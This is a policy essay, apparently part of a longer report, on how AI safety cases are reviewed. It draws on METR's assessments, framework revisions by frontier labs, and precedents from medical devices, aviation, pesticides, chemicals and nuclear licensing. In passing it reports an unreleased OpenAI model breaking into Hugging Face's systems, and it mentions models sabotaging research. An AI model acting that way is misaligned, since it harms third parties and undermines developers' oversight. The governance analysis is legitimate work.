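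The way a company measures something can have a similar effect. For its November estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, which showed scores growing 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A reviewer that looked only at Anthropic's scores would have missed this difference. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

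METR's record doesn't suggest that it became more deferential. It objected more strongly to the evidence on automated research than to the pilot, and in November it questioned Anthropic's position on the warning threshold. In the four-company assessment, it organized the evidence around its own questions about means, motive and opportunity. METR did accept each time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. But if the risk was low, a biased reviewer and an accurate one would both have said so, so its agreement doesn't show whether it was biased.

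In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators that are incompetent or too friendly to companies. A catastrophe would harm those scientists too, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Cotra also wants evaluators to investigate their own questions, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify cleanly.

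Publishing the evidence would also help competitors, who Cotra says learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But the November redactions show that the most informative evidence may also be the hardest to publish. When evidence is withheld, a second evaluator with the same access could partly check METR's assessment. If the two disagreed, outsiders would at least know that the evidence could be read in more than one way.

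## Whether early safety cases lower the standard or freeze it

The regulator in the Gulf of Mexico approved nearly the same weak spill plan five times. A weak early AI safety case could similarly lower the standard if later developers copied it and reviewers kept accepting it. Some critics expect this to happen. Others worry about ossification, in which an early way of showing safety becomes a requirement and remains one after the reasons for it no longer apply. A more hopeful view is that a strong first case raises what reviewers expect from everyone.

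### Lowering, raising and freezing

A reviewer lowers the standard by accepting more risk than before, and freezes it by asking for the same evidence every time, regardless of what has changed. The risk a frozen standard allows can still grow, even though the written requirements stay the same.

Suppose that Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, attacks its own filters 3,000 times and never gets through. By a statistical rule of thumb, no failures in n attempts gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 1,000. This works only if the test attacks resemble real ones. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and each success does 100,000 dollars of damage, the expected damage is at most

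10,000 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 1 million dollars a year.

The reviewer accepts this and asks every later developer for 3,000 clean attempts. Two years later, a criminal who gets past the newest model's filters can do ten times as much damage, so the same test has become too lax, allowing up to 10 million dollars in damage a year. Holding the damage at 1 million would take 30,000 clean attempts.

The same test would be too strict for a small model that teaches spelling, which could hardly hurt anyone even if its filters failed every time. For a model that might sabotage its developer's research, the test would address the wrong risk, because attacks by outsiders reveal almost nothing about whether the model would do this.

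### The argument that standards will fall

The argument that early safety cases lower the standard rests on the claim that they concern less dangerous systems. This was true of Anthropic's pilot report, since Claude Opus 4 was too weak for some gaps in the reasoning to matter. But developers often need a new kind of argument because a model has become too dangerous for the old kind. Fable 5 was the most capable model on general sale when the government stopped it. Later developers with weaker models could face a standard set for a stronger one.

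The argument then assumes that reviewers accept weaker evidence for these early systems, which would be reasonable if the systems are less dangerous. But reviewers are often strictest with things they haven't seen before. The device pioneers in Stern's data waited longer for approval than the companies that followed them, and Anthropic was put under export controls, while OpenAI received a request.

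Finally, later developers cite the first acceptance, which makes it awkward for the reviewer to ask them for more. A careful reviewer could reply that it accepted the argument only for a model of limited ability. METR did something like this when it looked for more reassurance about Opus 4.6 than it had needed for Opus 4. The first acceptance is most plausibly a constraint on reviewers where each product only has to resemble the last one, so nobody goes back to the original evidence.

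### The argument that standards will freeze

Reviewers save effort by relying on precedent. A reviewer who has spent months deciding that a test is good enough will not want to reopen the question for each applicant. This isn't always bad, because the reviewer can spend the saved time on whatever is new about the next model.

Companies also buy equipment, hire specialists and write procedures around the accepted method, which gives them a reason to oppose any change. But a company with a better or cheaper method has a reason to support it. In AI, the investment may not last long, since developers have to replace many of their tests when models reach the maximum score.

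Reviewers may also fear looking inconsistent. If Alder passed review with 3,000 attempts and the reviewer asks Birch for 30,000, Birch will complain of unfair treatment and may go to court. This fear doesn't always stop a regulator, as NuScale found with its radiation shielding. A reviewer that gives its reasons can usually defend a change, although a small office facing a large company may prefer to avoid the dispute.

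### Could a strong first case raise the standard?

A company that does something difficult makes it harder for others to say that it can't be done. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count this among the benefits of comparing companies in public. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar argument about its own safety framework, which it published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons much like Anthropic's. The order of events fits Anthropic's account, although Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit and the other companies might have acted anyway.

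Companies have adopted only some of each other's good practices. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could have had a much better framework by borrowing from each other.

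The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Even so, the gap in scores counts against the hopeful view. If no reviewer insists on the better practice, later companies have no reason to match a strong first case, even though they can use it as an example.

### Fifty years of citing earlier devices

American device law offers a longer record, because companies have been using predicates to get devices cleared since 1976. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, reviewed this route at the FDA's request in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. It concluded that similarity to an earlier device generally provides little evidence of safety, because nobody had systematically assessed the devices already on sale in 1976, where many chains of predicates begin. The institute recommended replacing the route, but said it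 was not suggesting that many devices on the market were unsafe. The FDA kept the route and set about improving it.

Surgical mesh, used to repair hernias and support weakened tissue, shows how limited the original evidence can be. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced which meshes companies had cited to get later ones cleared. Eleven had more than 100 descendants each. Two of those, including Mersilene Mesh with 183 descendants, were on sale before 1976, and the FDA's website has no safety information about them. Six had no public summary. The makers of the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none presented clinical data.

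Small differences can also build up along a chain of predicates, for example in materials, power sources or the part of the body where the device is used. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that researchers have blamed this "predicate creep" for some well-known failures, including metal-on-metal hip implants. The rule stayed the same, but the protection it gave patients may have weakened, so freezing a standard doesn't necessarily prevent it from falling in practice.

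### What the recall studies found

If weak precedents lead to weak products, devices cleared by comparison with a faulty earlier device should fail more often. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that the FDA had cleared for their similarity to an earlier device, called a predicate, and that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I covers faults that are likely to cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 44.1 per cent had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall, and 48.1 per cent later served as predicates.

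The same researchers found that devices with a recalled predicate were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices without one, according to ScienceBlog. American rules allow a company to cite a recalled device as a predicate, and the researchers said only Congress could change this.

The sixfold difference doesn't show that the precedent caused the later fault. A drug infusion pump can kill a patient if it fails, so an old pump and its successor are both more likely than a bandage to have a serious recall, whichever precedent their makers cited. The absolute risk may also be small. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 devices cleared by similarity, or 0.3 per cent. Six times that would be about 2 per cent.

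Comparisons with the stricter route for high-risk devices are even harder to interpret. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarizes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices, or 71 per cent, by similarity. But far more devices take that route. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA evaluated 13,199 similarity applications for low- and moderate-risk devices and only 217 original applications under the stricter route, a ratio of about 60 to one. Devices cleared by similarity therefore accounted for fewer of the serious recalls than their numbers would suggest.

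*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) measured recall risk for 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Devices cleared because they were similar to existing ones made up 97 per cent of those recalled. But at any given time after reaching the market, a device from the stricter route was 2.7 times as likely to have a recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk one. The FDA reserves the stricter route for the most dangerous products, such as heart valves, where a small fault can be fatal, so these figures don't mean that stricter review makes devices worse.

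By Zuckerman's count, 13 of the 80 devices were in the high-risk class, which is supposed to get the stricter review. They are the clearest sign in the recall data that the standard was lowered, because the lighter route had accepted products too dangerous for it.

More evidence before approval might not have prevented many of these recalls. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that went through the stricter route between 2014 and 2023, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They found that most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews did not predict which devices would have a serious recall, and concluded that regulators need to watch devices closely after approval.

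### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published his findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. In his view, a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

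People treated the Nimrod's long service record as a kind of precedent and concluded that nothing important remained to be found, although engineers had modified the aircraft since its first flight, including by adding the refuelling equipment. Months of public use without a catastrophe could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way, particularly if the developer has since given the model new tools.

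Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases as a method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

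Defenders accept much of this. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on assurance methods for decades, recommend that every case include defeaters, as the cyber template does, and that reviewers actively look for more. They also argue that any decision to approve a system rests on some argument, which is easier to attack once it is written down. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but shorten the documents and have the equipment's operators help write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

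Leveson's point about missing evidence is harder to answer. The Nimrod crash is only one accident, and nobody can count the accidents that good safety cases prevented. Defeaters should reduce the bias, but only if the reviewer has the time and authority to pursue them.

### Frontier AI and "paper safety"

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start too late. They also see a risk of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. In their view, AI researchers have justified safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but have left out much of what engineers in those industries do. If those techniques don't carry over to AI, the record of the other industries gives little reason to trust AI safety cases.

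Feakins and colleagues also object to freezing the standard. They are replying to an influential AI paper that proposed turning successful safety arguments into hard standards. They argue that a safety case has to keep changing with the system, and that fixed rules remove the flexibility that justified using safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion, which is close to Leveson's position.

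These criticisms concern method and mostly address published sketches and templates. They give reasons to expect weak safety cases but don't show that a weak one has led to an unsafe release. A total ban on fixed rules would also go too far. For instance, a minimum requirement to keep certain test records takes little effort to meet and is unlikely to become harmful when models change.

### Have developers weakened their own frameworks?

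The closest thing frontier AI has to a written standard with a history is a company's safety framework. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its own commitments, with no outside standard to prevent this. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so the claim needs checking.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frameworks from seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in a way that mattered, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these additions as changes lowers that share to 48 per cent.

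The table shows five of the revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Zhu counted commitments that moved in both directions as weakened; without these mixed cases, the weakened share falls from 75 to 70 per cent. AI models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, so no other person has confirmed the results. Counting also gives every commitment equal weight, although dropping a promise to pause could matter more than adding dozens of small duties.

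Some individual changes are easy to judge. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", which is harder for outsiders to check. Stelling and colleagues found that the same version also changed what the company says about updating a safety case after release. It had said that it "will" do this, through further attacks on the model and revised ideas about the threats, and it now says that it "may" if it thinks this necessary.

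By contrast, several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment or models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 covers manipulation, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation in spring 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

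A narrow version of ARI's claim is true, since all three companies have weakened some of their commitments, though not every change weakened them. These changes don't show that early safety cases lower standards, because the companies were revising their own rules, and no reviewer had accepted a weak case that others could cite.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important weakening was probably Anthropic's. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

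One of Anthropic's reasons was that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were released before the studies finished. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

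Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if the company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a serious argument, but it is also convenient for the company that makes it. Any developer could make it, and if they all did, none would stop. The argument is stronger for a company whose pause would change nothing than for a leading company, whose rivals might slow down if it paused.

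Anthropic's revision also moved away from a frozen standard. Its earlier policy listed particular controls for each level of danger, which the company now considers too rigid for future models. The revised policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, whatever the method, which is close to a safety case. The company can adapt this standard more easily, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has failed to meet it.

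### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

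Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how little a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic had a similar clause even before it dropped its commitment to pause. If a rival had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

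A rule that limits only the risk each release adds can let standards slide through a series of small steps. If each new release may add 10 per cent to the risk from models already on the market, the total after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. OpenAI's last condition partly guards against this, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival can move towards the least careful developer but never past it.

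The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others go ahead. A fixed promise may also do little to protect the public if the same danger already exists elsewhere. This defence is weakest when the company itself judges whether the danger exists elsewhere and nobody outside can check.

Rivals can also raise a standard. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if necessary when it is clearly ahead, or when all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will also try to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release. A single strong safety case could trigger this promise. But if even one careless competitor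 is close behind, neither promise to delay applies, and Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause.

### An old threshold that still worked

In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, long before such a model existed.

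OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

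Here an old standard seems to have protected people because it had stayed in place. The threshold was not the only reason, since another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework as its models approached the highest levels. It presented the revision as an extension, and had made its safeguards stricter in the meantime. Still, a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it should expect outsiders to compare the two versions closely.

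### Expiry dates and fresh arguments

Reviewers could limit both problems by making every acceptance temporary. British nuclear operators already review their safety cases in depth about every ten years, and NuScale's certification lasts 15 years. Those periods suit reactors, which change slowly. If the damage a model could do doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold before a one-year case came up for review. A three-month limit would hold the growth to about 40 per cent, but the developer would have to write four cases a year.

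| Remedy | What starts a new review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The calendar | The model may change sooner, or not at all |
| Fresh argument after a change | A new ability, tool or incident | Someone has to notice the change and report it |
| Ban on citing failed cases | The failure of an earlier system | Reviewers need a record of who relied on what |
| List of every changed commitment | A new version of a framework | Readers learn what changed, but can't undo it |

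Existing AI rules combine some of these. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. California requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu found that when companies gave an account of a revision, they left out 30 per cent of the important changes and described another 34 per cent only in general terms. Changes that weakened a framework were harder to find than improvements. Zhu therefore wants companies to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker, which would take very little effort.

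Fresh arguments are more useful than renewals, because a developer that only has to renew a case will probably just change the date and a few test results. The Nimrod safety case shows how easily people can fill in a form about an aircraft they already believe to be safe. When a model gains an important ability or one of the old case's assumptions fails, a reviewer could instead ask for a new list of hazards, written by someone who had no part in the last one and whose job is to argue that the model is unsafe. That would be excessive for a minor update.

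Expiry can also leave companies waiting for each other again. If Cedar's and Elm's safety cases lapse on the same day and the reviewer wants a new kind of argument, one of them has to go first again. If their right to sell ends with the old cases, they lose sales while they wait, so one of them will submit before long. If they may keep selling until the reviewer accepts a replacement, they lose nothing by waiting, and the old cases could stay in force for years after their expiry date.

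## Ways to share the cost of going first

If safety cases expire, or new models need new arguments, companies will repeatedly have to decide who goes first. In other industries, governments have tried to make this easier by moving part of the cost to later companies or taxpayers. These schemes reflect different ideas about who should pay.

### Who ought to pay?

The argument for leaving the cost with the first submitter is that it chose to build the product, expects to profit from it, and creates the danger that the safety case addresses. This is a good reason to make every developer pay to show that its own model is safe, but a weaker reason to make one developer pay for knowledge that rivals will use to compete away its profit, especially since that developer could have avoided the expense by waiting.

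Developers who follow might owe the first one something because they benefit from its work. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who gain from others' sacrifices in a joint enterprise owe a similar sacrifice in return. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers. He thought that someone who had enjoyed listening from the window had no duty to give up a day to take a turn, because that person never asked for the entertainment.

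Hart's argument supports charging a developer for what it chooses to reuse from a rival's safety case, though a high charge could keep small companies out of the market. Nozick's objection is a weak defense against that charge, because it concerns benefits people receive without choosing them. It better fits a developer that merely gets a better-trained reviewer, which is more like Nozick's listener at the window.

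The public might pay for a first safety case because it gains knowledge from it. Companies can share a good safety argument without using it up, so charging for it only discourages some of them from using it. That is a loss, because people are better off if careless developers copy careful ones. The objection is that taxpayers would support some of the world's richest companies, partly for work those companies would have done anyway, and that much of the benefit would go to developers in countries that paid nothing. A government could partly answer this objection by paying only for cases that the developer agrees to publish.

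None of these arguments accounts for the whole cost. A fair division would have each developer pay to test its own model, later developers pay for what they reuse from the first safety case, and the public pay to train the reviewer, though setting the price would be the hard part.

### Reused pesticide data

American pesticide law makes later applicants pay to use the first company's safety data. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evidence that it is safe, and the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* sets out when other companies may rely on that evidence. For ten years after the agency registers a new active ingredient, they need the first company's permission. Once any such period has ended, they can use data less than 15 years old without permission, as long as they first offer to pay. If the two sides can't agree on a price, an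 arbitrator sets it. The EPA takes no part in the dispute, and the later applicant doesn't have to wait for the result to get its registration.

Congress introduced compensation in 1972 and told the EPA to settle disputes over price. An official admitted to Congress in 1977 that the agency didn't know how. Meanwhile, lawsuits blocked followers' applications. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, representatives of the large manufacturers negotiated the switch to arbitration with groups representing the followers. Congress adopted arbitration in 1978 and removed the law's hints about how to calculate a fair price.

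*Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 law journal note, describes the first arbitration award under the new rules. Stauffer Chemical's patent on butylate, a weedkiller used on corn, had expired, and a competitor, PPG, wanted to rely on Stauffer's tests to sell its own version. The arbitrators put the cost of the relevant tests at 2.93 million dollars and told PPG to pay half. Because the data had let PPG enter the market some five years early, they added 15 cents for every pound PPG sold over ten years, or about 14 million dollars, so PPG could expect to pay more than five times what the tests had cost.

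The note argues that Congress meant followers to share only the cost of testing. It quotes a 1977 Justice Department warning that large companies could use compensation to price data "out of reach of small competing manufacturers". Stauffer could answer that it too had lost sales while waiting for approval, and that half the test costs would not make up for this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), declined to choose between the two methods because Congress had deliberately left the formula to the arbitrators.

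Both methods can set a different price from the one that would stop companies from waiting. In the Cedar and Elm example, that price was 7.5 million dollars. Half the cost of the first case would be 15 million, enough to make companies race to go first. A price based on early entry depends on how long the follower would have taken alone, which nobody can observe. Sharing only the cost of successful tests also leaves the pioneer to pay for any that failed. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says in *Pesticide Data Compensation Under FIFRA* that it won the first award to include a "risk premium", which could help cover failed tests.

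The pesticide scheme rewards useful evidence more than speed. Stauffer got nothing for tests that duplicated others. Congress has also used the scheme to encourage companies to register pesticides for minor uses, which they might otherwise neglect. A company can gain one more year of exclusive use for every three minor uses it registers, up to three years.

Secrecy need not be a major obstacle, since a company that applies later to sell the same pesticide can rely on data already in the EPA's files. An AI reviewer could similarly keep one developer's confidential biology test, run it on a rival's model and have the rival pay the developer. The bigger difficulty is that two AI models are never the same, whereas PPG was selling the same chemical as Stauffer. Compensation would therefore work for test methods and for scores from human volunteers, but not for most results about a particular model.

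Payments would also have to be much faster. The Stauffer hearings filled 2,700 pages, and the companies were still in court three years after the award. Canada's pesticide scheme normally limits arbitration to 120 days, which would suit AI better.

Payments spread over time can also stop if the follower leaves the market. Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* (2016) describes how Drexel, a pesticide company, agreed to let another company, Albaugh, sell atrazine under its registration if Albaugh paid half of whatever Drexel owed Syngenta for data. When Drexel heard that Albaugh might stop selling atrazine, it quickly paid Syngenta $1.5 million and billed Albaugh for half. Albaugh ended the contract, and a court later held that it owed nothing towards Drexel's three further payments. A ten-year royalty would be even less reliable for an AI model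 that its developer replaces after ten months. A fixed fee, due when the follower submits, would avoid this problem, and the follower would know the price in advance.

### Joint registration of chemicals in Europe

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, companies share the work before they submit. Companies that make or import the same substance belong to one registration. A lead registrant sends in the main file, and the others refer to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires them to list what each piece of data cost, and a company pays only for the data it needs for its own registration. If they can't agree on a formula for splitting the costs, they pay equal shares. When another company joins later, the earlier ones get some of their money back.

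This kind of agreement could end the wait between Cedar and Elm. Preparing one case and adapting it for the second model would cost $30 million + $10 million = $40 million, or $20 million each. Neither would get a head start, but each would be $5 million better off than in the waiting game.

Many chemical companies preferred someone else to take the lead. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by outside consultants, asked companies about the 2018 registration deadline. Sixty per cent expected to lead no registrations, compared with 52 per cent in 2013. Some companies that wanted to start early had trouble finding partners, and the consultants warned that in some groups nobody might act until it was too late. The survey had only 97 answers for 2018, and companies made the remaining substances in smaller amounts,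 so leading was less profitable.

Sharing was also expensive to organise. In the consultants' worked example, based on survey answers, five companies shared a bill of 200,000 euros, 55 per cent of it for administration. The smallest company paid between 21 and more than 500 times as much per kilogram as the largest, depending on the formula, and equal shares were hardest on it.

The lead registrant can recover its costs, but has trouble charging for time and risk. Suppose it paid 40,000 euros in 2010. At a return of 8 per cent a year, that money would have grown to about 74,000 euros by 2018, so a company that joins in 2018 at the original price has done much better than the lead registrant. Many groups raised the price for latecomers by around 10 per cent a year, partly to make up for this and partly to encourage companies to join early.

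A dispute over a dye called Acid Orange 7 showed the limits of such charges. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *BoA Issues Landmark Decision In Data Sharing Dispute*, the lead registrant wanted an extra 8 per cent a year, plus 15 per cent on the value of each study. Negotiations lasted from 2012 to 2017 and failed. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then let the newcomers refer to four animal studies without an agreement, and its appeal board upheld the decision in 2019. The board found the lead registrant's terms unfair or discriminatory, but still allowed the company to recover costs it could justify.

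ECHA lists five decisions between 28 August 2023 and 9 January 2024. All five favoured the newcomer, and three involved delay by the other side. Rules like these protect small followers from being overcharged, but they also mean a company can do better by joining late.

A joint file can also spread mistakes. In 2019, when the law required ECHA to check only 5 per cent of registrations, the agency called missing or inadequate information a "serious issue". The EU raised the minimum to 20 per cent the following year. A group of companies can still rely on a file that no official has examined closely, much as the oil companies in the Gulf relied on one contractor's text.

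Frontier developers could use this approach for work that doesn't depend on a particular system, such as identifying ways AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They would be less willing to pool details of their safeguards. Confidentiality was also a concern in the chemical industry, where ten of 23 small and medium-sized companies that had opted out of a joint registration gave it as a reason.

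### Six months without generic competitors

A company that wants to sell a cheap copy of a patented drug in the United States may first have to show that the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its product. This can mean years in court, and if the company wins, every other generic manufacturer benefits. Since 1984, American law has therefore offered the first challenger 180 days in which the FDA can't approve later challengers' generics.

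The same reward would shorten the wait between Cedar and Elm. If Elm had to stay off the market for six months after Cedar's approval, it would lose 9 million dollars, at 1.5 million a month. The advantage of going second would fall from 15 million dollars to 6 million, and the average wait would fall from five months to two. If Cedar also made more than 6 million dollars in extra profit during those six months, the two companies would race to be first.

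Generic drug companies raced to file first. Some sent people to camp outside the FDA's offices, for weeks in some cases, so that they could file on the first possible day. In 2003 the agency decided that all companies filing that day would share the exclusivity. The first challenger has to file a substantially complete application, but it doesn't need the best legal argument.

The reward also gave the original manufacturer a reason to pay the first challenger to delay its launch, because the challenger's exclusivity could then hold up everyone behind it. The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2010 that deals in which manufacturers paid generic companies to stay out of the market cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. Congress had already changed the rules in 2003 so that a challenger can lose its exclusivity if it waits too long, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments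 can break competition law.

Exclusivity is a poor fit for frontier AI. A six-month exclusivity period can cover most of a model's useful life, so the first submitter might never face a competitor with a similar model. Rivals would also have to keep safe models off the market only because they submitted second. Exclusive rights over a safety method would be worse, because they would stop other developers from using it.

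### Paying for the first reactor licences

The United States has used public money to help companies license new kinds of reactor. Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, the Department of Energy can award prizes to the first company in each of five categories to reach the final stage of approval, such as an operating licence. One category is for the first advanced reactor of any kind, and another is for the first that can use material recovered from spent fuel. The prize covers the fees the company paid to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, if Congress supplies the money. The act also cut the hourly fee for all advanced reactor applicants by more than half.

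A prize that depends on approval gives nobody a reason to file a weak application. But the prize refunds only fees, which were about a seventh of what NuScale said it had spent. If the regulator's fees made up the same share of Cedar's 30 million dollars, a refund would be worth a little over 4 million. The average wait would fall from five months to about three and a half. The money also arrives after approval, which is too late for a company like Acorn that might run out of cash during the review.

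Under an earlier programme, Nuclear Power 2010, the government paid up to half the cost of a licence application that others could copy, and paid it while the work was under way. A group of power companies covered the rest. Regulators settled each common question once and applied the answer to every plant with the same design. The Vogtle plant in Georgia got its licence in February 2012, and the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina got one for the same design the following month. Sharing the cost of licensing didn't make the reactors affordable, though. Vogtle opened years late, and the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned their two new reactors in 2017.

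Congress addressed delay separately in 2005, when it offered to insure the first two new reactors for up to $500 million each against losses from delays caused by regulators or lawsuits. The next four could get cover for half their losses, up to $250 million each. The insurance excluded delays that were the company's own fault. For an AI developer that mainly fears losing its lead, insurance like this would be more useful than a refund of fees. But someone would have to decide who caused each delay, and NuScale and its regulator still disagree about who caused NuScale's.

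AI prizes would need categories that outlast any single model. For example, a government could offer a prize for the first accepted argument that safeguards make a model with dangerous hacking abilities safe to release, whichever model that is. If the government paid only after the developer had published the argument and outside experts had tried to find flaws in it, the prize would also reward quality. The published version could leave out details that would help an attacker.

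### Advice before submission

Reviewers can also reduce the cost of going first by saying early what they want. The FDA meets device companies for free before they apply, while the NRC bills by the hour for similar meetings. Early advice saves the first submitter from some unnecessary tests. Reviews of heart devices got shorter after the FDA issued guidance on them, which suggests that such advice can also save time. Because the advice doesn't reward companies for submitting early, it won't push them to compete to be first.

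Early advice is less valuable if the reviewer can change its mind. For some drug trials, the FDA agrees in writing that the design is good enough to support approval. Amarin had such an agreement for a trial testing whether its fish-oil drug, Vascepa, lowered fats in the blood. The trial succeeded, but the FDA withdrew the agreement in 2013 because studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering those fats prevents heart attacks. Amarin had to wait until 2019 for the FDA to approve the wider use, after a much larger trial found that Vascepa reduced heart attacks and strokes. Although the FDA's scientific objection was reasonable, Amarin bore the cost of the change.

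AI reviewers will have to change their minds more often, since each generation of models can make earlier evidence obsolete. They could promise to stand by their advice on one named model for a few months, unless they discover a serious new danger. The promise would be of some use to the developer without binding the reviewer on the next model.

Private advice also helps only the company that asks for it. The US Internal Revenue Service publishes its private rulings with the taxpayer's name removed, although other taxpayers can't rely on them as precedents. A reviewer of AI safety cases could likewise publish its advice without naming the developer. There are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess which one had asked, but they would still learn what the reviewer advised.

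### Government reviewers for frontier AI

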